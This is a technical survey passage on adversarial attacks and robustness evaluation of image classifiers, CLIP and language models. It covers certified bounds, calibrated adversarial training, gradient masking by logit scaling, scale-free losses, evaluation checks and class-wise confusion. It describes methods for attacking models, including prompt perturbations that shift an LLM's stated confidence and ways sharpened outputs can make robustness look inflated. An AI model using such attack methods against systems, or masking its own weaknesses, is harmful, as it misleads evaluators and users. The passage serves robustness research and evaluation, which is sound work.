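A defence that resists one attack may fail against a better one, so guarantees are attractive. Obadinma and colleagues describe work by Kumar and colleagues (2020) that certifies the confidence of a smoothed classifier, which averages its outputs over many noisy copies of an image. Because this average can only change slowly as the image changes, researchers can calculate how far an attacker could move the confidence. Emde and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from single predictions to worst-case bounds on calibration error.

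A bound on each image's confidence can limit a score for the whole test set. Suppose a certificate guarantees that no change within the budget can flip an image's predicted label or move its confidence outside the range from $l$ to $u$. The squared error is then at most $(1-l)^2$ if the prediction is right and $u^2$ if it is wrong. With 90% accuracy, $l = 0.80$ for the right predictions and $u = 0.70$ for the wrong ones, the average squared error is at most 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.085. ECE is harder to bound tightly because the gap in a bin depends on which other images the attacker moves into it.

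Obadinma and colleagues compared certified lower bounds on confidence for original images and for images under their own attacks. The bounds did not differ significantly, but the attacks did affect the smoothed classifier's accuracy. The researchers consider these certification methods too limited in efficiency and accuracy to remove the need for other defences.

### Training a model to reject attacked inputs

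Stutz and colleagues criticize standard adversarial training because it trains the model to be confident everywhere within the perturbation budget but does nothing to lower that confidence just outside it. An attacker can therefore find confident errors by using a slightly larger or different kind of change. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains the model to become uncertain as an image moves away from the original, so that the user can reject attacked images with a confidence threshold.

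Each training batch is half clean and half attacked. The attack maximizes confidence in a wrong class, since only confident errors would pass the threshold. The training target for an attacked image is a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

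Here $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The exponent makes the target for the true class fall quickly as this change grows. With ten classes, the target is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 when the change is a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 when it is half the budget, the same as for every other class.

To test the method, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images. They ran up to seven attacks with many restarts and counted the most confident result for each image. The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-10 among images that pass the threshold. An attacked image is included if at least one permitted version of it passes.

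| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.06 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limited Euclidean size | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Limited total change | 100.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| A few pixels changed freely | 84.7 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, but much better against most other attacks. It gave little protection when the per-pixel budget was doubled. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, however, CCAT was also better against the attack used in training, with an error rate of 39.1% compared with 56.0% for adversarial training.

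A network adversarially trained with TRADES did better against the familiar CIFAR-10 attack, with 43.5%, but it had roughly ten times as many weights as CCAT's network. It still did worse than CCAT against the last three attacks in the table.

On SVHN, the best single attack run against CCAT produced an error rate of 23.6%, while all 84 runs combined produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A tester who relied on one run would have considerably overestimated CCAT's advantage, and a more thorough search might reduce that advantage further.

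An attacker can also exploit rejection by making the system refuse images. CCAT trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images even when its predicted class is right, so this should be easy. The error rate doesn't count these refusals. If a person reviews rejected images, the refusals create extra work rather than mistakes, but a self-driving car may have nobody to review them.

### Vision-language and language models

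Researchers have since applied similar ideas to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, and so can handle classes it wasn't specifically trained on. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks often made CLIP less uncertain as well as less accurate. Even with a budget of 1/255, AutoAttack reduced its mean accuracy over 16 datasets from 64.5% to 0.5%. An attack that keeps raising cross-entropy tends to lower uncertainty, even though we might expect attacked images to be harder to classify.

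Their remedy, uncertainty-calibrated adversarial fine-tuning (UCAT), makes use of information that softmax discards. CLIP's score for each class is the cosine similarity between the image and the class description. UCAT converts each one into an amount of evidence:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{\cos_k + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

If an attack lowers every similarity by 0.07, the softmax probabilities stay the same but the total evidence falls by 63%. UCAT trains the model to classify attacked images correctly while keeping the total evidence and each class's share of it close to their values on the clean image.

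| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA, an earlier fine-tuning method | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| TGA-ZSR, a later one | 49.9% | 30.5% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 30.6% |

UCAT's advantage in accuracy is mainly on clean images, since it is almost level with TGA-ZSR under attack. When Lu and colleagues matched only the softmax probabilities instead of the evidence, accuracy was 45.1% on clean images and 28.8% under AutoAttack, so the total evidence seems to matter. On satellite images, UCAT's accuracy under attack was only 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for TeCoA. Lu and colleagues suggest that what CLIP originally learned about such images is too weak to be worth preserving.

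In a harder test with a budget of 2/255, UCAT had the highest robust accuracy and a lower ECE than the earlier methods. ECE largely follows mean confidence at such low accuracies, but Lu and colleagues also report that UCAT's uncertainty identified errors better, which is more useful evidence for someone who wants to reject bad predictions.

Language models can express confidence in words, and attackers can also target that. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested multiple-choice questions on general, medical and legal topics, mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Their attacks made small changes to the wording or added text to the prompt to lower the model's stated confidence. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences tested were ineffective or made the problem worse.

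Averaged over models, datasets and ways of asking for confidence, an attack that replaced words with synonyms lowered stated confidence by 5.8 percentage points and changed 22% of the answers that had been correct. An attack that randomly replaced, reordered or removed words lowered confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42% of those answers.

An image classifier's confidence and predicted class come from the same probabilities, so an attack that lowers confidence far enough must bring the image close to a change of label. The confidence percentage in a language model's output has no such fixed connection to its answer, so the answer can change while the percentage stays nearly the same.

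The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so the effects may differ considerably in size in current systems. The attacks only tried to lower confidence. An unusually low percentage gives users a reason to check the answer, but an attack that raised the stated confidence of wrong answers would remove that warning.

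## How a model's confidence can make attacks look weaker than they are

Measured robust accuracy is too high whenever the attack misses a change to the input that would have fooled the model. A model's confidence can cause these misses because most attacks use the model's probabilities to search for such changes. Very high confidence can leave an attack with no gradient to follow, and very low confidence can lead it in a poor direction. Reporting confidence therefore also helps readers check whether the accuracy figure is too high.

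### How very high confidence hides the gradient

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $\alpha$ changes no predicted class. It can't change the true robust accuracy either, because any altered image that fools the original model also fools the rescaled one. But it does change the cross-entropy loss that PGD tries to raise. Take a two-class model whose true logit exceeds the other by a margin $m$. After rescaling, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha m})$, and its gradient with respect to the image $x$ is

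$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{\alpha m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

The direction comes from $\nabla_x m$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The fraction in front of it sets the length. The table gives the fraction's value for an image with a margin of 4.

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Confidence | Fraction in front of $\nabla_x m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000001 |
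| 30 | 120 | 1 to 51 decimal places | about 10⁻⁵¹ |

PGD usually takes only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one if computers stored numbers exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, multiplying the logits by 5 is enough to make the true class's probability round to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that lowers the true class's logit then becomes zero, leaving only the part that raises the other class's logit. With a factor of 30, both parts round to zero and PGD cannot leave its starting point.

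Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, but PGD became far more effective once they divided the logits by a constant. When they ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy, the defence's accuracy was 79.7%, barely below its 81.3% on clean images. With a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, its accuracy fell to 41.2%. Another defence had 89.5% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0% under the scale-invariant loss.

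Attacks that use no gradients can fail for the same reason. Many attacks on text classifiers try out replacement words and watch how the probabilities respond, but if confidence stays at almost 1 whatever they try, they learn very little. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with DeBERTa, a language model that they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They sharpened its outputs by dividing the logits by a small temperature, which left every prediction unchanged. They then let the attacker undo the sharpening in three steps:

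1. Fit a new temperature on clean, labelled reviews.
2. Run the attack on a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
3. Give the altered reviews to the original, sharpened model.

| Attack | Accuracy of the original model | Sharpened model | Sharpened model, attacker recalibrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
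| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

The sharpened model appeared up to three times as robust, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the attacker recalibrated.

Developers can also make attacks look weaker by accident, when their training method makes a model overconfident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method, produced an average confidence of 99.97% and an accuracy of 56.5% under the TextFooler attack, but accuracy fell to 18.4% after recalibration. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalizes gradients during training. Adding this step to ordinary training raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%, and recalibration brought it back down to 18.8%.

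Sharpening was hard to detect from average confidence on clean reviews, which was 97.1% for the original model and 99.98% for the sharpened one. The difference was much clearer on reviews altered by PWWS, where the original model averaged 86.0% and the sharpened one 99.95%.

### How flat outputs misdirect an attack

Low confidence affects the direction of the gradient only in models with more than two classes, where the attack raises each wrong logit in proportion to that class's probability, even though only one of them has to overtake the true class. Suppose a ten-class model gives a cat photograph logits of 0.3 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. Dog is the obvious target, but it gets only 13% of the weight the attack puts on the wrong classes.

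| Logits multiplied by | Confidence in "cat" | Dog's share of the weight on wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |

Sharpening concentrates the attack on dog. Too much sharpening makes the gradients vanish again, since multiplying these logits by 2,000 would put cat's logit 200 above dog's. An attacker therefore needs a temperature somewhere in between.

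Tian, Kuang and colleagues argue in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) that images near a decision boundary often have flat outputs, which keep PGD from finding an effective direction. They built an attack that sharpens the outputs at every step and tested it on four CIFAR-10 defences, multiplying the logits by 2, 5, 10 or 50. The table gives the most damaging setting they report for each defence.

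| Defence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under sharpened PGD | Logits multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.1% | 51.8% | 2 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 54.6% | 5 |
| MART | 58.2% | 54.3% | 5 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 60.7% | 50.4% | 50 |

Hypersphere embedding, which normalizes the network's features and final-layer weights, went from the best of the four to the worst. Its outputs were much flatter than the others'. Recall fell by 16.9 percentage points for cats and 24.9 for deer, the two classes with the flattest outputs. Standard adversarial training produced steeper outputs and lost only 0.3 points.

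Sharpening does not help the attacker on every image. Under standard adversarial training, recall for cars, horses and trucks rose slightly with sharpening. A tester should therefore run the attack at several temperatures, including the original one, and count an image as a failure if any run succeeds. This would give a lower accuracy than choosing the best single temperature for each model, unless all the runs fooled the same images.

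### Published defences with unusual confidence

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of these problems in 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. Two had an average confidence of 0.948 on clean images, compared with 0.666 for most of the others. Another two never gave any class a probability above 0.51. PGD with cross-entropy overstated the robust accuracy of all four by more than seven percentage points relative to stronger attacks, a much larger error than for the other 15.

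The next table shows how these four models did against AutoAttack's version of PGD with three losses. DLR is AutoAttack's scale-free loss. Jitter, which Schwinn and colleagues designed, rescales each image's logits to a fixed range and adds random noise, so that the attack explores more of the wrong classes.

| Defence | Confidence | Cross-entropy | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted hidden space | High | 19.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
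| Margin maximization | High | 50.1% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| Manifold regularization | Low | 52.3% | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| Hypersphere embedding | Low | 61.6% | 56.3% | 54.5% |

The model with a restricted hidden space had very large logits, and its apparent robustness collapsed when the loss no longer depended on their scale. For manifold regularization, rescaling the logits lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%, and adding noise caused most of the remaining drop. A longer run with Jitter reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

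Margin maximization fits this explanation less well. Its confidence was high, but the DLR attack did no better than cross-entropy, so vanishing gradients were probably not the main problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that DLR never changed the label of a car or a truck. When Croce and Hein aimed a version of DLR at nine wrong classes in turn, accuracy fell to 41.7%. The model's unusual confidence was a correct sign that its robustness was overstated, but it didn't identify the cause.

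### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein designed DLR, short for difference of logits ratio, so that rescaling could not affect it. If $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 4, 2 and 0, with the true class first, this loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 30 gives −60/120, which is also −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The older Carlini–Wagner loss uses only the numerator. It avoids the softmax and so helps with large logits, but its value still grows with their scale.

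AutoAttack runs PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted version of DLR. On 49 models, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points worse than the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse.

A tester needs both DLR and cross-entropy, because an attack using one loss can fail where an attack using the other succeeds. DLR requires a third logit, so it cannot test a two-class model such as the film-review classifier. It can also fail when the outputs are almost equal, because the denominator becomes tiny. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in a defence that adds an extra class for rejected inputs, where accuracy was 20% under DLR but 2% under cross-entropy. The reverse happened with defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the softmax, where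 accuracy was 99% under cross-entropy and 0% under DLR.

### Checks that expose a failed attack

Several of the sanity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend can reveal these failures without any knowledge of their cause:

- **Run an attack that uses no gradients.** It should almost always do worse than one that does, both overall and on individual images. If it does better, the model is probably hiding its gradients. The defence that kept 89.5% under cross-entropy kept only 35.8% under the gradient-free Square Attack.
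- **Run a hard-label attack**, which sees only the predicted class. Rescaling the logits cannot affect it, because no predicted class changes. Such attacks are slow and need many more queries.
- **Transfer attacked images from a similar model.** The attacker then needs no gradients from the defended model.
- **Remove the limit on the size of the change.** Accuracy should fall to zero, since an unlimited attack could simply replace the image with one from another class. An attack whose gradients have all vanished fails this check.
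- **Double the number of steps.** If more images fail, the first run was too short. A stable result is less informative, because an attack with no gradient stays stuck however long it runs.

They also advise trying random noise within the budget, and confirming that attacks with many steps beat those with one.

No single check catches every case. Square Attack left the margin-maximizing model with 55.5% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for PGD with cross-entropy, so comparing overall accuracy did not reveal a problem, but the full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 41.4%. In Raina and colleagues' experiments, transferring altered reviews from the ordinary model to the DDi-AT model lowered accuracy less than recalibrating did. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient".

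Pintor and colleagues automated some of these checks. For defensive distillation, their software detected both the unusable gradients and the failure of the unlimited attack. It also flagged all six robust image classifiers they took from recent publications, because the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images tested for each. For one of the six, Croce and Hein had lowered the originally reported accuracy by only three percentage points. A failed check is a reason to improve the attack, but it doesn't show how far off the reported accuracy is.

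### What current evaluations do

AutoAttack covers much of this by default, because its four attacks work in different ways. Its developers added automatic warnings in September 2021, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. Pintor and colleagues write that the warnings cover problems such as randomness and zero gradients, and that RobustBench flags a result when accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks. They caution that the flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients, as Square Attack does, is harder. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) also warns that gradient-free attacks can be weak against randomized ensembles that hide their gradients.

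Text classifiers need extra care because popular text attacks rely on the model's probabilities and DLR is unavailable for two-class tasks. Raina and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature before the attack as a minimum. This didn't help against a model whose confidence they had flattened to almost exactly 50%. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 21.0% before fitting and 21.9% after. Searching directly for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy reduced it to 17.8%, the same as for the original model, but this search takes much longer because it requires repeated attacks.

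### When to distrust a high robust accuracy

High robust accuracy combined with extreme confidence is a reason to suspect that the attack failed, particularly if the tester used only cross-entropy. Confidence is best judged against that of models trained in a similar way. An average of 0.948 stood out among adversarially trained image classifiers, but it would be unremarkable for an ordinary network. A robustness result is more convincing if it holds under both cross-entropy and a scale-free loss, at several temperatures, and under a hard-label attack.

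A model can be extremely confident and still be robust. Multiplying a robust model's logits by 100 raises its confidence without making it any easier to fool. In Schwinn and colleagues' comparison, the hypersphere model's accuracy was overstated by about seven points, but its 54.5% accuracy under Jitter was still higher than that of 10 of the other 18 models. Raina and colleagues improved robustness by training at a temperature of 200, which pushes the logits of different classes apart. With recalibration during the attack, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% without the high training temperature.

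Ordinary confidence doesn't guarantee that an attack is working properly either. Randomness can interfere with an attack at any level of confidence, and a developer can use temperature scaling to make extreme confidence look normal. The scaling may also lower the measured robust accuracy, because the attack now works properly. If changing only the temperature changes this accuracy, the higher value was wrong.

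## Which classes fail under adversarial attack

Besides measuring robust accuracy, a tester can build a confusion matrix from the labels the classifier gives to attacked images. The matrix shows which classes lost correct predictions and which labels replaced them.

### Subtracting one confusion matrix from another

Measuring an attack's effect on each class takes three steps:

1. Classify the clean test images and count the results in a confusion matrix.
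2. Attack the same images, classify them again and fill in a second matrix.
3. Subtract the first matrix from the second, cell by cell.

Both matrices cover the same images, so each row of their difference sums to zero. The diagonal cell gives the change in correct predictions for that class, and the other cells in the row show which wrong labels became more common. If the classes differ in size, the tester should first divide each row by its total.

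Tian and colleagues report one such row, for the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. They trained the network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. They then attacked the trained network with their sharpened version of PGD.

| Predicted class | Clean cats | Attacked cats | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
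| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 | −448 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 | +166 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 | +75 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | +75 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 | +39 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | +38 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 | +19 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 | +16 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 | +12 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 | +8 |

Recall for cats fell from 71.0% to 26.2%, and the network classified attacked cats as dogs almost as often as it classified them correctly. Dog, frog and deer account for 316 of the 448 lost correct predictions. The number of cats classified as automobiles had the largest relative increase, from 4 to 16, but that is only 12 more images. Ratios are therefore a poor guide when the clean counts are small.

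The attack changed how many cat images were misclassified much more than it changed which classes they were mistaken for. Other animals made up 86% of the wrong labels on clean cat images and 87% on attacked ones. The clean confusion matrix would have been a good guide to which wrong labels attacked cats would get, but not to how many would be misclassified.

These are net changes. If the network classifies a clean cat image as a frog and the attacked version as a deer, the frog count falls by one and the deer count rises by one, although both predictions were wrong. A tester who wants to follow individual images needs a separate table of clean predictions against attacked predictions. Testers should also report whether they attacked images that were already misclassified. Attacking those images cannot lower robust accuracy further, but it can move them between off-diagonal cells.

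### Measuring the gap between classes

With ten or more classes, it helps to summarize the differences in recall. Tian and colleagues define two measures for this. If $a_k$ is the recall of class $k$ and $\bar{a}$ is the average recall over all $K$ classes, then

$$\text{class variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - \bar{a})^2, \qquad \text{best–worst gap} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$$

The next table gives the class recalls, in percent, for a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training under FGSM and the stronger PGD attack.

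| Class | FGSM | PGD | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 81.2 | 71.6 | 9.6 |
| Truck | 78.5 | 66.8 | 11.7 |
| Airplane | 73.7 | 63.8 | 9.9 |
| Ship | 78.5 | 63.1 | 15.4 |
| Horse | 72.5 | 59.5 | 13.0 |
| Frog | 73.9 | 57.4 | 16.5 |
| Bird | 51.9 | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Dog | 49.4 | 38.6 | 10.8 |
| Deer | 54.2 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| Cat | 41.5 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| All classes | 65.5 | 52.1 | 13.4 |

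Under PGD, the class variance is 224.3, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The gap is 46.3 points, and accuracy on the worst class, cats, is 25.3%. A reader who saw only the overall accuracy of 52.1% would overestimate the network's robustness on cats by a factor of two.

Class variance and the gap can both look good for a useless classifier, since a network that gets every image wrong scores zero on each. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) attacked two versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ordinary version had an average error of 94% under PGD, and its standard deviation between classes was only 4.7 points because nearly every class had failed. The adversarially trained version had an average error of 70% and a standard deviation of 15.8 points.

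Worst-class accuracy avoids this problem, but it is measured on few images and tends to come out too low when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If a classifier's true recall were 25% in all 100 classes, the lowest measured recall would usually be around 15% by chance alone.

The worst-class error is one minus the worst-class accuracy. In a matrix with true classes in rows, it is the largest sum of off-diagonal entries in any row, after dividing each row by its total. For the attacked cats above, that sum is 0.738. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, put true classes in columns and set the diagonal to zero, so in their notation it is the largest column sum:

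$$\text{worst-class error} = \max_j \sum_i C_{ij} = \lVert C \rVert_1$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$'s images that the classifier labels as class $i$, so the off-diagonal cells in column $j$ show how class $j$'s images are misclassified. Readers need to check whether a published matrix has the same orientation, because if its rows and columns are swapped, those cells show images from other classes that were labeled as class $j$.

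### The same classes stay weak

Tian and colleagues tested four defences against five attacks. In all 20 combinations, automobile had the highest recall and cat the lowest. By contrast, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the dog class did worst under most corruptions.

Stronger attacks tend to lower accuracy most in the weak classes. The gap was wider under PGD than under FGSM for all four defences, and for the network in the table above it grew from 39.7 to 46.3 points. This wasn't true of every class, since ships lost more accuracy than dogs. Tian and colleagues suggest that many images in the weak classes lie close to a decision boundary, where a stronger attack can find a way to push them across. When they attacked the same network with images designed to fool a different one, which is a much weaker test, the gap was only 19.4 points.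 A weak attack can therefore make a network look both more robust and more consistent across classes than it is.

Adversarial training widens the gap between the best and worst classes. The table gives this gap in percentage points for ordinary networks on clean images and for adversarially trained networks under attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
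|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

This comparison changes both the training and the test images, so it cannot separate their effects. Benz and colleagues tested both kinds of training on clean CIFAR-10 images and found that the worst class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. The training itself therefore causes much of the widening of the gap. The effect seems smaller on ImageNet, where Amerehi and Healy found that the standard deviation of class errors on clean images rose from 15.7 to 17.8 points.

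Changing the network design doesn't remove the pattern. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's accuracy deviated from the average, then compared these profiles across networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape. For ordinary networks of different designs, the similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet. For five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, it was above 0.92. Changing the optimizer, learning-rate schedule or weight decay made almost no difference. MNIST was the exception, with a similarity of only 0.64 between two designs, perhaps because networks that classify nearly every digit correctly make few errors that could form a pattern.

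In each of these CIFAR sets, every class has the same number of training images, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the result. Benz and colleagues think it happens because some classes share many visual features with another class.

### Why attacked images land in similar classes

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* that an attack that only has to cause an error will find whichever wrong class is most vulnerable, so the confusion matrix reflects how close the classes are. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also steers the attack toward the most probable wrong class. If a network gives a clean cat image a 10% probability of being a dog and a 0.1% probability of being a ship, the attack starts by pushing toward dog 100 times as hard as toward ship.

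The ten CIFAR-10 classes fall into two larger groups, or superclasses, of six animals and four vehicles. If the network chose wrong labels at random, 56% of misclassified cats would be labeled as other animals, compared with the 87% in the example above. Tian and colleagues found similar blocks in the confusion matrices of other datasets. The confusions were also roughly symmetrical, with dogs mislabeled as cats about as often as cats were mislabeled as dogs. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, networks often confused 6 and 8. Benz and colleagues sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by superclass and found that an ordinary network confused different kinds of people with one another but almost never with reptiles.

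Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the similar class. Their attack had made the network misclassify 200 cat images as dogs. When they retrained it without dog images, 119 of those cat images withstood the attack, but the network still misclassified the other 81 as something else.

Under attack, a network tends to confuse the classes it represents as similar, and that similarity may depend on the background. One study gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but under attack the network mainly confused digits with the same background. The study then replaced the backgrounds of the CIFAR-10 cats with plain white. Recall for cats under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, and the number of cats labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136. This helps diagnose the confusion, but it would not work as a fix in a deployed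 classifier, because changing only the cat images requires already knowing which images contain cats.

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very similar. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They attacked the images using one network and tested whether the altered images also fooled another. In 71% of the 289,244 successful attacks, the second network's wrong label had been among its top five for the original image. The next table shows how often the wrong label stayed within a group of related classes, and how often it would if wrong labels were random.

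| True class belongs to | Classes in group | Wrong label in same group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| Buildings | 14 | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Misclassified animals tend to be labeled as other animals, but misclassified mechanisms are labeled as other mechanisms hardly more often than chance, probably because mechanisms share a function but not an appearance. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack in the same way as misreading a road sign. Testers can address this by also reporting how often the predicted label falls outside the true superclass. For example, a network with 40% robust accuracy might still recognize 90% of attacked dogs as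 some kind of dog.

The 71% figure applies only to attacks that transfer between networks. Ozbulak and colleagues also allowed each pixel to change by up to 38/255, nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the result may not hold for a direct attack with a small budget.

In some kinds of data, errors can spread beyond similar classes. Hyperspectral images, which are common in satellite mapping, record many wavelengths for each pixel. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports that after adversarial training, errors from many classes collapsed into a single dominant class on two hyperspectral datasets, but not on ordinary photographs. This collapse appears as one heavily filled column in the confusion matrix, while a list of class recalls would not show it.

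### When the attacker chooses the wrong class

The diagonal of a confusion matrix computed under attack shows the share of each class still classified correctly, but the off-diagonal cells depend on the attack's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error, while a targeted one pushes inputs toward a class the attacker has chosen. If a tester chooses truck as the target for every cat image, the truck cell may become the largest in the cat row even though cats look nothing like trucks. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) makes the choice of target part of the test, running five attacks with both the class most similar in meaning to the true one and the least similar as targets.

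Even when the attacker isn't aiming for a particular class, an image that could be pushed into several wrong classes appears in only one cell of the confusion matrix. A low count of cats classified as dogs therefore doesn't prove that cats are hard to turn into dogs. With AutoAttack, the recorded label can depend on which attack ran first and, for its targeted attack, on the order of the targets, so two testers could get the same robust accuracy but different confusion matrices.

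Where one mistake matters much more than others, as in malware detection, the tester should use an attack that tries to cause that mistake. Repeating this for every pair of classes gives a matrix showing what share of each class an attacker can get misclassified as each other class. A row can add up to more than 100%, because different attacks may get the same image misclassified as different classes. With ten classes, this takes nine targeted attacks per image, but with 1,000 classes it usually takes too much compute, so the tester must pick the pairs that matter.

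### Giving weak classes more weight

Most fixes give the weak classes more weight during training. When the classes are equal in size, standard adversarial training minimizes the unweighted average of $R_k$ over classes, where $R_k$ is the average loss on attacked training images of class $k$. A reweighted method minimizes $\sum_k w_k R_k$, with larger weights $w_k$ for classes that perform badly.

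After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight by 0.05 if its accuracy was at or below average and lowered it by 0.05 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the gap between average accuracy and the worst class's accuracy under attack from more than 30 points to about 15. But overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. Recall for cats rose by only about 7 points, so more than half of the narrowing came from the fall in the average.

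They also tested giving one class a fixed, much larger weight. In an ordinarily trained network, a weight of 100 for cats raised their recall on clean images from 83.7% to 97.0% but cut overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%. Average recall for the other nine classes must have fallen from 94% to 57%, presumably because the network had started classifying many of their images as cats. A developer who tracked only recall for cats would have mistaken this for an improvement.

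TRADES has a setting that controls how strongly it penalizes changes in the output under attack. Tian and colleagues reduced it from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone. Recall under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. This left the two classes almost level, but dogs lost slightly more than cats gained.

Later methods choose the weights more systematically. Zhi and colleagues train against the worst mix of classes within a set distance from equal proportions. The distance limit $\eta$ controls how far the weights can move, and their method, CODAT, has an exact solution:

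$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the class losses and $s$ is their standard deviation. With $\eta = 0.25$, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above average gets twice the normal weight. Using these weights is equivalent to minimizing $\bar{R} + \sqrt{\eta}\,s$, so the network is penalized directly for differences between classes.

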